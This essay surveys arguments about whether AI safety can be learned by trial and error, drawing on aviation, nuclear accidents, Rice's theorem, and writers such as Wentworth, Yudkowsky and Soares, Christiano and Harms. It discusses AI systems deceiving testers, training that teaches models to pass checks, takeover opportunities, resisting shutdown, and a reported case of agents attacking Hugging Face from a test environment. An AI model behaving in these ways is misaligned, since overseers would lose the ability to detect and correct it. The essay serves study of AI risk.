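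The fourth premise describes systems that do not exist yet. Developers generally fix the weights of today's frontier models before release, so new factors appear mainly with the next model generation or when people connect the model to new tools. Landry and Ellen mean machinery that keeps learning in use and also repairs and replaces its own hardware. Every such change alters the conditions under which the other parts work.

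### How well older engineering fits the premises

The Comet is a good example of the second premise, but the Boeing panel is a poor one. Boeing's engineers knew that the panel needed bolts, but workers removed it for a repair and put it back without them. The company had failed to apply what it already knew. The factory owners who ran boilers above their rated pressure didn't lack engineering knowledge either. Landry could count each lapse of attention as another missing factor, but the premise would then be true by definition, since a "factor" would be anything that ever contributed to an accident.

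There is also little evidence for the third premise as Landry states it. Nobody has counted the unknown factors in an airliner, and new materials and designs keep adding to them. The passenger death rate has fallen anyway, partly because designers keep reserves against causes they haven't identified. The 737 landed with a hole in its side and everyone on board alive, though luck helped, because the seat beside the hole was empty. Aviation became safe without running out of unknown factors, so a learning system might not need to run out of them to be safe either.

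### When a growing number is dangerous

Whether a system is safe depends on the total danger from its unknown factors, and this can shrink while their number grows. Let h₁ be the probability that some unknown factor causes a catastrophe in the first year, h₂ the probability in the second year if the first passes safely, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

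If each yearly risk is below 100%, there is a chance of surviving indefinitely only when all the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Three illustrative cases start from the same risk of 1%:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 4 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Falls to 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |
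| Falls by a twentieth each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The system could gain thousands of new unknown factors every year in any of these cases. If the risk falls to 1/2%, 1/3% and so on in successive years, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ years to drop to one half. A commenter on Petillo's post raised this difficulty, supposing that the claimed proofs relied on infinite time, and Petillo replied that they do not. Landry has estimated that self-sufficient machinery would destroy the ecosystem within 500 years. The reasons offered, such as how quickly machines can copy software, explain why the process might be faster than biological evolution, but they don't yield that figure.

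Engineers can reduce the danger from unknown factors by limiting what a system can do. Samuel could not foresee his program's strategies, but he knew it would make only legal checkers moves, so the worst possible outcome was a lost game. Such limits are much harder to set for a system that writes software and uses the internet. They may also have weaknesses that nobody has thought of, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

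### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry and Ellen expect the danger to grow because of what they call substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. They picture a superintelligence as a population of parts, including programs, chips, robots and factories. These parts change through learning, repair and replacement. Some changes happen to make a part more likely to last or be copied, and parts with those changes become more common, whatever the system's original goals were.

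Selection can work fast. If one part in a million has a change that gets it copied 10% more often than the others in each cycle, parts with that change will make up half the population after about 145 cycles. Petillo compares such changes to cancer cells that escape the immune system. They can also be compared to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats and makes infected rats lose their fear of cats, which shows that a very simple organism can redirect a far more capable one. Ellen adds that a change need not harm the machinery. If it helps the machinery grow, the system has no reason of its own to remove it.

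The rest of the argument is that machines need conditions that would kill people, such as the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon chips. On this view, the machinery changes the planet to meet these needs as it spreads, and all biological life eventually dies as a side effect. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves without people, and concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

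But selection requires inheritance. If a factory makes every part from one checked master design, a change in a single part is lost when that part wears out, even if the change was useful. Chip makers and software companies already work this way. Landry and Ellen would answer that a learning system also has to revise its master designs and checking programs, and that these will drift too. That is possible, but the system would then be choosing the changes to its designs, and its choices could work against selection as well as with it.

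Petillo claims only that the theory is plausible, not that it is true. His version depends on the claim that keeping a superintelligence to its goals takes more control than any system can have, and Ellen agreed that this was the crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not give one. He said that people first had to spend time on the shape of the argument and that the formal reasoning used an unfamiliar language. Mathematicians have sometimes been slow to accept correct proofs for such reasons, but a claim that something is impossible in principle remains a conjecture until other people can check the proof.

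### Whether a more capable system could correct itself

Most of the criticism in the thread was about control. One commenter accepted that some errors are nearly inevitable but denied that they must build up. The commenter argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by operating them below their limits and adding backups, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. Another commenter thought the theory assumed an "incompetent superintelligence" that put too little effort into monitoring itself. Petillo replied that the superintelligence would fall short, but only because the task is impossible, so more effort would not help.

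He illustrates the impossibility with the three-body problem. When three bodies orbit each other, even a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow exponentially, so long-range predictions fail. But a controller can often keep a system on course without long-range predictions. Suppose a machine drifts 1 millimetre off course and the error doubles every day. Without correction, it will be more than a kilometre off course after 20 days. If an operator brings the error back to 1 millimetre each day, it never exceeds 2 millimetres.

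Ellen's reply concentrates on a further requirement, that the operator must be able to see the error. A computer can protect stored data by keeping three copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. This works because the computer has an exact standard of correctness, which is that the bit should not have changed. Nobody has such a standard for a trained network, let alone for an automated economy, where a change may be an improvement or the beginning of a disaster. If three copies of a system share the same error about human welfare, they will agree with each other, and a majority vote will not reveal the error.

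Ellen also argues that greater intelligence requires more components, and that the possible interactions between them grow exponentially. Twenty components form 190 pairs but more than a million groups of two or more. Engineers keep this manageable by preventing most parts from affecting each other, and few of the remaining combinations are dangerous. A trained network is harder to divide this way because its weights work together.

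Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence that cared about people would foresee that it was going to turn dangerous and shut itself down first. Landry objected that it might have other goals by then, and that, according to the argument, its care for people would not last. Petillo thought timing would matter. A system still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. If its parts had already spread around the world, an attempted shutdown could favour the parts that were hardest to switch off.

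### Firms, markets and immune systems

The argument seems to prove too much, because its four premises also fit systems that people have lived with for a long time. The immune system keeps producing cells with partly random receptors, some of which would attack the body. The body destroys many of these cells before they mature, and the ones it misses can lead to autoimmune disease, but most people live for decades without dying of it. Firms also learn and reorganise in ways that regulators cannot foresee, and markets favour the firms that grow. Some firms do great harm, but people have so far been able to limit the damage.

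Landry and Ellen's side can reply that these systems depend on the people they might harm, since immune cells die with the body and firms need living workers and customers. Petillo makes a similar point about industry and the natural environment. People have some hope of not destroying their environment because they would die with it, and they have learned from local collapses. An AI made of silicon would lack this incentive. Petillo asked about creatures bioengineered to do the work of AI and was told that substrate-needs convergence would apply to them little or not at all. Ellen does not exempt firms permanently, since he would count an economy that no longer needed people at any stage of production as an AI system of the dangerous kind.

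This reply answers the objection, but the argument now needs more than an endless supply of unknown factors. For catastrophe to follow, the machinery must also be able to do without people, and its needs must override every limit on its growth. Petillo says that sceptics should have to explain why selection would leave any part of the biosphere alone for ever. But the theory claims that safety is impossible, so its defenders have to rule out every arrangement that might work, including one in which people keep control of the energy supply and the chip factories. Current AI systems can't operate without people to supply their electricity and replace their hardware, so the theory does not yet apply to them.

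### What the impossibility results establish

Landry and others also appeal to results in mathematics and computer science. The best known is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

This holds for safety too, because no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a dangerous command. If a checker could, it could also tell whether any program P will ever finish. It would check a new program that runs P in isolation and sends the dangerous command only if P finishes, so the new program is dangerous exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish.

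The theorem doesn't rule out proving that particular designs are safe. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that only prints the number zero is harmless. Programmers can also write in a restricted style that makes proofs easier, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject any program it doesn't approve. This checking method excludes some safe programs but lets no dangerous ones through, provided that the programmers have defined danger correctly.

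A neural network with fixed weights calculates each output in a limited number of steps, so a tester could in principle check it by trying every input, and Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values. Mathematicians can sometimes prove something about many inputs at once, but they need a precise definition of a safe output, which is hard to give for most of what people ask an AI to do.

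The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected dozens of impossibility results from different fields, and he argues that people will not be able to fully explain, predict or control advanced AI. His argument about prediction resembles Samuel's experience with checkers. If people could foresee every move of a smarter player, they would play just as well. They can still predict that the player will follow the rules and probably win. Safety may require only predictions of that kind, such as that a system will not act outside certain limits.

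Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved in principle. This is a fair challenge to those who take a solution for granted, but the lack of a proof does not make the problem unsolvable. Ellen himself gives examples on both sides: flying machines, which once seemed impossible, and perpetual motion machines, which are impossible because they would break the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody has identified a law that a safe superintelligence would have to break.

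Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test to sort every future AI system into safe and unsafe. Developers could instead build systems that are easier to check, by fixing the weights after testing and limiting the actions a system can take. These restrictions make a system less able to adapt to new tasks, so developers who accept them may lose customers to less restrictive competitors.

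## The view that the decisive failure allows no second attempt

Other writers accept that safety knowledge about AI accumulates, and several think people could eventually learn to make a superintelligence safe. But they doubt that this knowledge will cover the most important case. If an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could investigate the failure and build a better system.

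### Bostrom on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Humanity as a whole recovered from epidemics, world wars and the Chernobyl accident, and he argues that it learned to manage danger through repeated disasters of this kind. Nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for preventive measures beforehand.

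Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that people created. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculation. Scientists now know that igniting the atmosphere was physically impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test a risk because people could only act on what they knew at the time.

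Such a calculation may be wrong. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), points out that most of the risk may come from that possibility. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true chance is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure. Hansson would put lifeboats on a supposedly unsinkable ship for the same reason, but it is hard to think of an equivalent safeguard against a catastrophe that threatens everyone on Earth.

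Bostrom adds the qualification that milder versions of a disaster sometimes help people estimate the risk of a larger one, as small meteor impacts do for large ones, though most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. He also warns that institutions often handle hypothetical dangers badly and may use them to justify aggression or oppressive security measures. The first qualification matters more for AI. A large meteor obeys the same physics as a small one, but researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would fail in the same ways as a chatbot.

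### How the cycle of correction can break

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks repeated correction can also fail long before any final catastrophe. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity will probably survive if people can see AI's problems and keep correcting them. If AI kills everyone, something probably stopped this correction from working. So he wants researchers to focus on cases where correction fails. His argument is about where research is most useful, and it doesn't show that those cases are likely.

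Other researchers had already described two such cases. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first version after the jump has to be safe, or an AI might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth describes simpler failures that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

One is that people hide problems instead of solving them. He imagines a software executive who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the executive's dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, but the executive no longer sees it.

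Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, has the same effect. Raters systematically overlook some kinds of fault, and training favours answers whose faults they overlook. Suppose a model gives 1,000 faulty answers in a test, and raters notice the faults in 800 of them. Further training removes 95% of the faults that raters notice but only 20% of the others, which leaves 40 visible faults and 160 hidden ones. The total has fallen by 80%, but the developers see a fall of 95%, and they can't see most of the faults that remain.

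Anthropic's "Bumpers" proposal (2025) is open to this objection. Under the proposal, developers would look for warning signs of misalignment, correct the model and repeat until it appeared well aligned. They would change their plans if it kept failing in the same ways, and keep monitoring it after release. But a model might stop showing warning signs either because training removed the cause or because training taught it to pass the checks. Developers can guard against the second possibility by never training the model on the results of some tests.

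Another failure Wentworth describes occurs when nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no ordinary laboratory test could have revealed what decades of exposure would do to people. Governments eventually banned it, but Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021, about a century after its invention. Correction was slow, but it worked because people could still act despite the harm.

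Developers can also succeed at the wrong thing by improving whatever they can measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the difference between persuading a man to vote for a candidate and helping him decide whether he should. A campaigner can learn to persuade by trial and error because votes can be counted, but this method works badly for helping the man decide, because nobody can easily measure whether his vote will bring about the society he wants. Bridge designers already know what they want from a bridge, whereas deciding what people should want from a superintelligence is part of the alignment problem.

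Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here. He replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century abilities. His reply implies that these failures are usually survivable until someone builds a system powerful enough to make them fatal.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the gap between before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around that transition. Adler emphasises in a review of the same title that they do not think alignment is impossible. Given enough attempts, they would expect scientists to solve it, as the pioneers of flight solved their problem, though some of those pioneers died. They fear that a failure with superintelligence would kill everyone, including the scientists who might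 have learned from it.

People who hold this view divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, so developers can test and correct it. In the second, an AI could do both, so it must never try. Developers must then rely on safety methods they could test only in the first period.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this with choosing a dictator. Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would abuse absolute power, so it makes him the mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

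Developers could try to make the test more realistic by convincing a weak AI that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI which falls for this differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. To apply the result to a superintelligence, developers would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not test that theory beforehand. Having several superintelligences police each other doesn't avoid the problem, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

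The book uses older engineering projects to show how hard this is. Before NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander, engineers could only approximate the Martian atmosphere, and the lander apparently crashed in 1999. The mission cost more than $100 million, but NASA could try again, and in 2008 it landed a spacecraft of related design. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is harder because space engineers have precise theories of flight, even to unfamiliar places, and because a lost probe doesn't end the world.

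Power in a nuclear reactor can grow too fast for operators to respond. Splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms, and the power grows if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. A small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late. While the reaction depends on these, the power takes most of a minute to double if each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, which leaves operators time to act. If the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, there may be 10,000 generations in a second. The same 0.1% then multiplies the power by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, within that second. Physicists know exactly where this threshold lies, but as Adler notes, nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

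Unlike the load on a bridge, an attacker in computer security searches for weaknesses. If a program fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, but a skilled attacker may work out where it is. *AI safety mindset* applies this reasoning to AI systems that may become cleverer than their designers and pursue their objectives in ways nobody foresaw. If they do, a low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection.

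These comparisons make a good case that a first attempt in unfamiliar conditions can go wrong even with capable engineers, but they don't establish that a superintelligence would want to harm anyone. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate argument that training produces goals the developers did not intend. They argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) that an AI trained to seem friendly will probably not stay friendly once it has invented new technology and given itself new options. A reader who rejects this argument can accept that there is only one attempt and still expect it to succeed.

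Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, also has doubts about the single-attempt argument. Developers might detect a misaligned system early and switch it off before it could escape. The detection scheme would then have to work the first time, so the same problem would apply to it. Adler still feels that some such scheme should make the project more robust, though he would not want to rely on it when the stakes are so high.

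### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Some engineers do build things that have to work first time. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, spent several years at a firm where colleagues made guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and an instrument package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona. He did not build these himself. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes how such teams work:

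1. They specify exactly what the device must do. A sensor might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift.
2. They establish the conditions it will face, including temperature, vibration and any adversary who may try to disrupt it.
3. They build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. The models include component failures, so they also indicate where the device needs backups, safety margins or inspections.
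4. They compare these models with simulations and laboratory tests that produce many measurements. An unexpected measurement may reveal an unknown factor even if the device passes.
5. They test the complete device in realistic conditions where they can, and expect the measurements to match the predictions.
6. They check the parts, code and assembly throughout construction, and investigate faults and near misses, which are events that could have become accidents but did not.

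The Comet shows why the fourth step requires measurements as well as a passed test. De Havilland's test cabin passed, but after the crashes investigators measured higher stresses at the window corners than the company had calculated. If De Havilland had compared measured and predicted stresses there earlier, it could have discovered that its model was wrong.

Byrnes's colleagues could expose their solar instrument to heat and radiation in a laboratory, but they could not test it in the corona beforehand. It still worked because they understood the device and its surroundings well enough to predict how it would behave.

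The probe approached the Sun more gradually than this suggests. On its first close approach, in November 2018, it stayed about 24 million kilometres from the Sun's surface. It entered the corona in 2021 and came within about 6 million kilometres in December 2024, where sunlight is roughly 13 times as strong as on the first approach. Nobody could repair the probe, but its operators could compare each pass with their predictions before the next. The instrument had to survive the corona on its first visit, but by then the team had learned a lot from earlier passes in milder conditions.

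Byrnes argues that developers of AGI lack every element of this method. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud-computing business, because none existed. Nobody can list the conditions the AGI will face either, since it and others like it may transform the world. Developers have no model that predicts its decisions from its components, so they can't make the quantitative comparisons that expose unknown factors. A full-scale test would have to include a real opportunity to take power. He also thinks AI companies lack the culture, the time and usually the desire to do such painstaking work.

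Byrnes doubts that a long list of things the AGI must never do, such as breaking the law, would help. He expects an AGI that follows the letter of the list to find loopholes, however long the list is. If developers can make it follow the spirit, he thinks "Don't do bad things" would be enough. This is his main disagreement with Achiam's call for detailed written specifications. Byrnes suspects that a useful specification would describe the AGI's motives or disposition, but he admits he doesn't know how to write or test one.

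A commenter on the post proposed starting with narrower goals, such as making a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car could be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He calls this a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and use. The narrower goal is worth achieving, since a car that fails on a dry track will not do better in the rain, but achieving it is little evidence that the system will work in harder conditions.

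He also denies that gradual progress solves the problem. Suppose people fear that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere. Testing one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, will not make the full-sized bomb safe. Physicists with a theory of how the air heats and cools could use the small tests to check its predictions. Without a theory, they would learn only that the atmosphere had not ignited yet.

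### Christiano's reply about learning beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn from experiments and failures before it, which Christiano rejects. The engineers of the solar probe also had to succeed the first time but could learn a great deal beforehand.

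Christiano points out that researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and try to understand what happens inside trained networks. They can also study an AI's tendency to deceive its developers before any AI can deceive them reliably. Yudkowsky fears that deception will hide all the other problems. Christiano answers that researchers should therefore solve deception first, so that they can study the others.

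He also doubts that developers will face one enormous distribution shift. They keep training their systems as the systems become more capable, so they don't have to rely on a weak AI's alignment carrying over to a superintelligence. He does not expect an AI to hide a dangerous ability until it is fully developed, because developers constantly reward impressive results. This discourages holding back, so weaker forms of the ability should appear first. The argument is stronger for hidden abilities than for hidden motives, because a system can do impressive work whatever it intends to do later.

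Christiano thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. Customers may buy an AI whose long-term goals nobody has checked, whereas airlines would not have bought more Comets without a solution to the fatigue problem. He thinks this lack of commercial pressure makes the problem much harder for institutions but has less effect on its scientific difficulty.

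### Harms on whether refinement could still succeed

Max Harms expects repeated refinement to fail, but disputes that anyone can know this in advance. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Harms imagines a human-level AI called Yunna that runs in thousands of copies. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown), but the training is imperfect, so she may go wrong in unfamiliar conditions. A very cautious team reads her thoughts, controls how many copies run and sets traps to catch misbehaviour. Harms asks whether this team could gradually make her fully corrigible.

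He groups Wentworth's concerns into three and guesses how likely each is to bring disaster: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility means. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 11%

Harms presents this as thinking aloud. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. The chance of success would be 30% if the dangers occurred together as often as possible. It would be zero if they occurred together as rarely as possible, because the three risks add up to more than 100%.

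Harms compares the team's task with teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation may have copied the answer, but a teacher can remove the student's devices, set harder problems and ask for explanations. Each success is further evidence that the student understands. Similarly, the team could give some copies of Yunna the impression that nobody was watching and see whether they still behaved well.

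A commenter, apparently Wentworth, replied that this kind of training rewards what Yunna says about her thoughts and doesn't directly shape the thoughts themselves. She could learn to describe a search for her own faults without carrying it out. The commenter also argued that people who measure a proxy for something hard to observe usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the proxy. That is too strong as a general rule. Engineers routinely rely on indirect measurements, and they can do so because they have checked the relation, for example by comparing a strain gauge's reading with a known load. Nobody has yet calibrated a test of an AI's motives in this way.

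### Whether a sharp line separates before from after

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether AI will cross from one period to the other in a single step. In the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher describes Bob moving from small programming tasks to work as an intern, a manager and perhaps the real mayor of a town, with a newer Bob taking over at each stage. To surprise everyone at the end, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in other work. The researcher instead expects visible failures that grow in size, so if disaster still follows, people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

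Another participant replied that developers get no second attempt after the last failure, however many early failures came before it. Developers may catch some scheming, retrain the model and see no more of it. The training may have changed the model's aims, or the model may now avoid thinking about a takeover until one could succeed. Developers could be certain which had happened only if the model had a real opportunity to take over. The researcher thought the second explanation unlikely, since an early model would have to care about a takeover that only a much later model could attempt.

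Another participant in the discussion noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Old knowledge fails under new conditions only if they differ in a way that affects the result, and the argument that conditions change once an AI can take over doesn't establish this by itself. Its defenders answer that the difference is obviously relevant, because an AI that could take over has a reason to try that a weaker AI lacks. But it has that reason only if it already has aims that make a takeover worthwhile, and earlier testing is meant to discover whether it does.

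Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's laws to show how a successful theory can fail outside the range where people have tested it. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in 100 million. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. The only early hints of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would have stopped a profitable project because of one of these anomalies.

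But the error in Newton's formula grows smoothly. It is already about 0.75% at a tenth of the speed of light, so engineers building faster and faster craft would notice it well before they depended on the highest speeds. If alignment methods deteriorate in this way, gradual development gives developers time to respond. If an AI instead behaves well only because it is too weak to do otherwise, its behaviour could look perfect until it is strong enough to misbehave.

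### How much weaker systems reveal about stronger ones

A simple calculation separates the two positions. Suppose AI becomes powerful enough to take over in ten steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that the existing safety method stops working. Developers can repair a failure at any of the first nine steps, but a failure at the tenth is fatal:

| How development proceeds | Chance of catastrophe |
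|---|---|
| Ten separate steps, with every earlier failure found and repaired | 10% |
| Ten separate steps, with half of the earlier failures remaining hidden until the last | 43% |
| One leap covering all ten steps | 65% |

Small steps therefore help a great deal, as Christiano argues, but hidden problems remove much of the benefit, as Wentworth fears. The table also gives the tenth step the same risk as the others. If each repair teaches developers something general about alignment, that risk should be well below 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far higher, because this is the first step at which the AI can succeed in a takeover.

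Evidence that safety methods carry over from one model generation to the next would support the lower figure, but so far all of it comes from systems too weak to take over. Developers most need to know why a model behaves well. It may have aims that it will keep as it grows more capable, in which case tests of weaker models are informative about stronger ones. But if it behaves well because misbehaviour would fail, more tests of the same kind will keep giving good results without reducing the danger. Researchers would have to understand the model's internal workings well enough to predict what it would do with a real opportunity to take over in order to tell these cases apart before the last step.

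## The view that accumulation depends on stable designs and survivable failures

People who disagree about AI safety often cite the same history of aviation. Sociologists and historians of engineering agree that airliners became safe because people learned from failures, but they think this worked only because manufacturers kept building nearly the same aircraft, airlines flew thousands of them, and the industry survived each crash and could look for the cause. Engineers without these advantages may learn much less from their failures, however skilled they are.

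### Downer's explanation of airliner reliability

US regulators expect each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for more than a billion flight hours between failures. The sociologist John Downer thinks tests and calculations can't establish such a figure, although airliners' service record is consistent with it. He tries to explain how this is possible in *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017).

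Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines" in which each step is harder than the last. In his example, a system that is 99.99% reliable fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. Its designers have to know about anything dangerous that happens about that often, such as a strange combination of inputs that crashes the software. With each added nine, they have to know about events ten times rarer, so at 99.999% they need to know about those that happen once in 100,000 hours. One failure in a billion hours is five steps beyond one in 10,000.

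No laboratory can run a test for a billion hours. A test must also resemble real use in every way that matters. To simulate bird strikes, for example, engine makers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about the right species, number and speed, and nobody can list everything that might make the test unrealistic.

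Engineers who add backups can calculate a much higher reliability than they can test, but the calculation assumes that the backups fail independently. In June 1982, a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, and they restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), the industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

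Downer's solution is that regulators base their predictions of a new airliner's reliability on how often earlier airliners failed, not really on tests. They check that the design changes will do no harm and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change their designs very cautiously. To make aircraft safer, the industry also has to investigate failures and correct their causes. The lessons are often so specific that a large change in design would make them useless.

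Concorde, the supersonic airliner, differed from the usual airliner design in its wings, alloys, cruising altitude and much else. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which Downer considers a far worse record than that of ordinary jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft type with a true rate of one fatal accident per million flights would still have about a 5% chance of at least one in 50,000 flights.

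### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Downer's main example of what tests can miss is Aloha Airlines flight 243, described in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010). In 1988, the old Boeing 737 had climbed to 24,000 feet over Hawaii when the roof of its front cabin tore away. A flight attendant fell to her death and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A growing crack was supposed to turn when it met a strap, so that a single panel would flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Boeing's engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. They also put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice its intended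 life, and found no major cracks.

But in some early 737s, the glue between overlapping sheets of skin had bonded badly. Salt water seeped into the gaps and corroded the metal, which put more stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred, but they believed that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. On flight 243, many small cracks in a row suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain. Boeing's test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory.

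Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning a failure caused by a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be false. He expects more such accidents in innovative systems, whose designers rely on beliefs that have had less testing in use. Nobody has decades of records on how a new composite (fibres set in resin) ages, even when it is used in something as simple as a panel. According to *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation*, aluminium aircraft became safe by trial and error, and engineers kept the results as rules of thumb and company know-how, very little of which carries over to composites.

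Flight 243 is a less clear example than Downer needs. US investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, Boeing had been warning airlines about the badly bonded joints for years, and the FAA required some inspections of them in 1987. Downer accepts that people may interpret the accident differently, but says his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that if even the best-tested beliefs can be false, some accidents must come from false beliefs. This is sound, but it doesn't show how many such accidents to expect in a particular field.

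### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained unavoidable accidents differently in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. According to RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, he blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways people don't foresee, and tight coupling means that trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in its sociology department won't stop work in physics.

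Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A minor fault interrupted the flow of water to the plant's steam generators. Someone had left valves in the backup supply closed, and a tag hid a light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, but its indicator made it appear shut. Each fault was ordinary, but together they misled the operators until much of the core had melted.

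Perrow called such accidents normal because he considered them inevitable, though not common. Suppose a plant has a billion possible fatal combinations of small faults, each with a one in a billion chance of occurring in a given period. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. When one does, engineers can prevent that combination from happening again, but this removes only a billionth of the risk. They learn much more from an epistemic accident, because one false belief may endanger every aircraft of the same type:

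| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Familiar small faults combine in an unforeseen way | A reasonable engineering belief is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Innovative systems |
| Likely to happen again in the same way | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new | A fault in their theories or tests |

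Three Mile Island itself does not fit the left-hand column well. In 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there misread the situation at first too. The reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. After the 1979 accident, the industry improved its training and control rooms. People may therefore be able to learn more from a normal accident than the theory implies.

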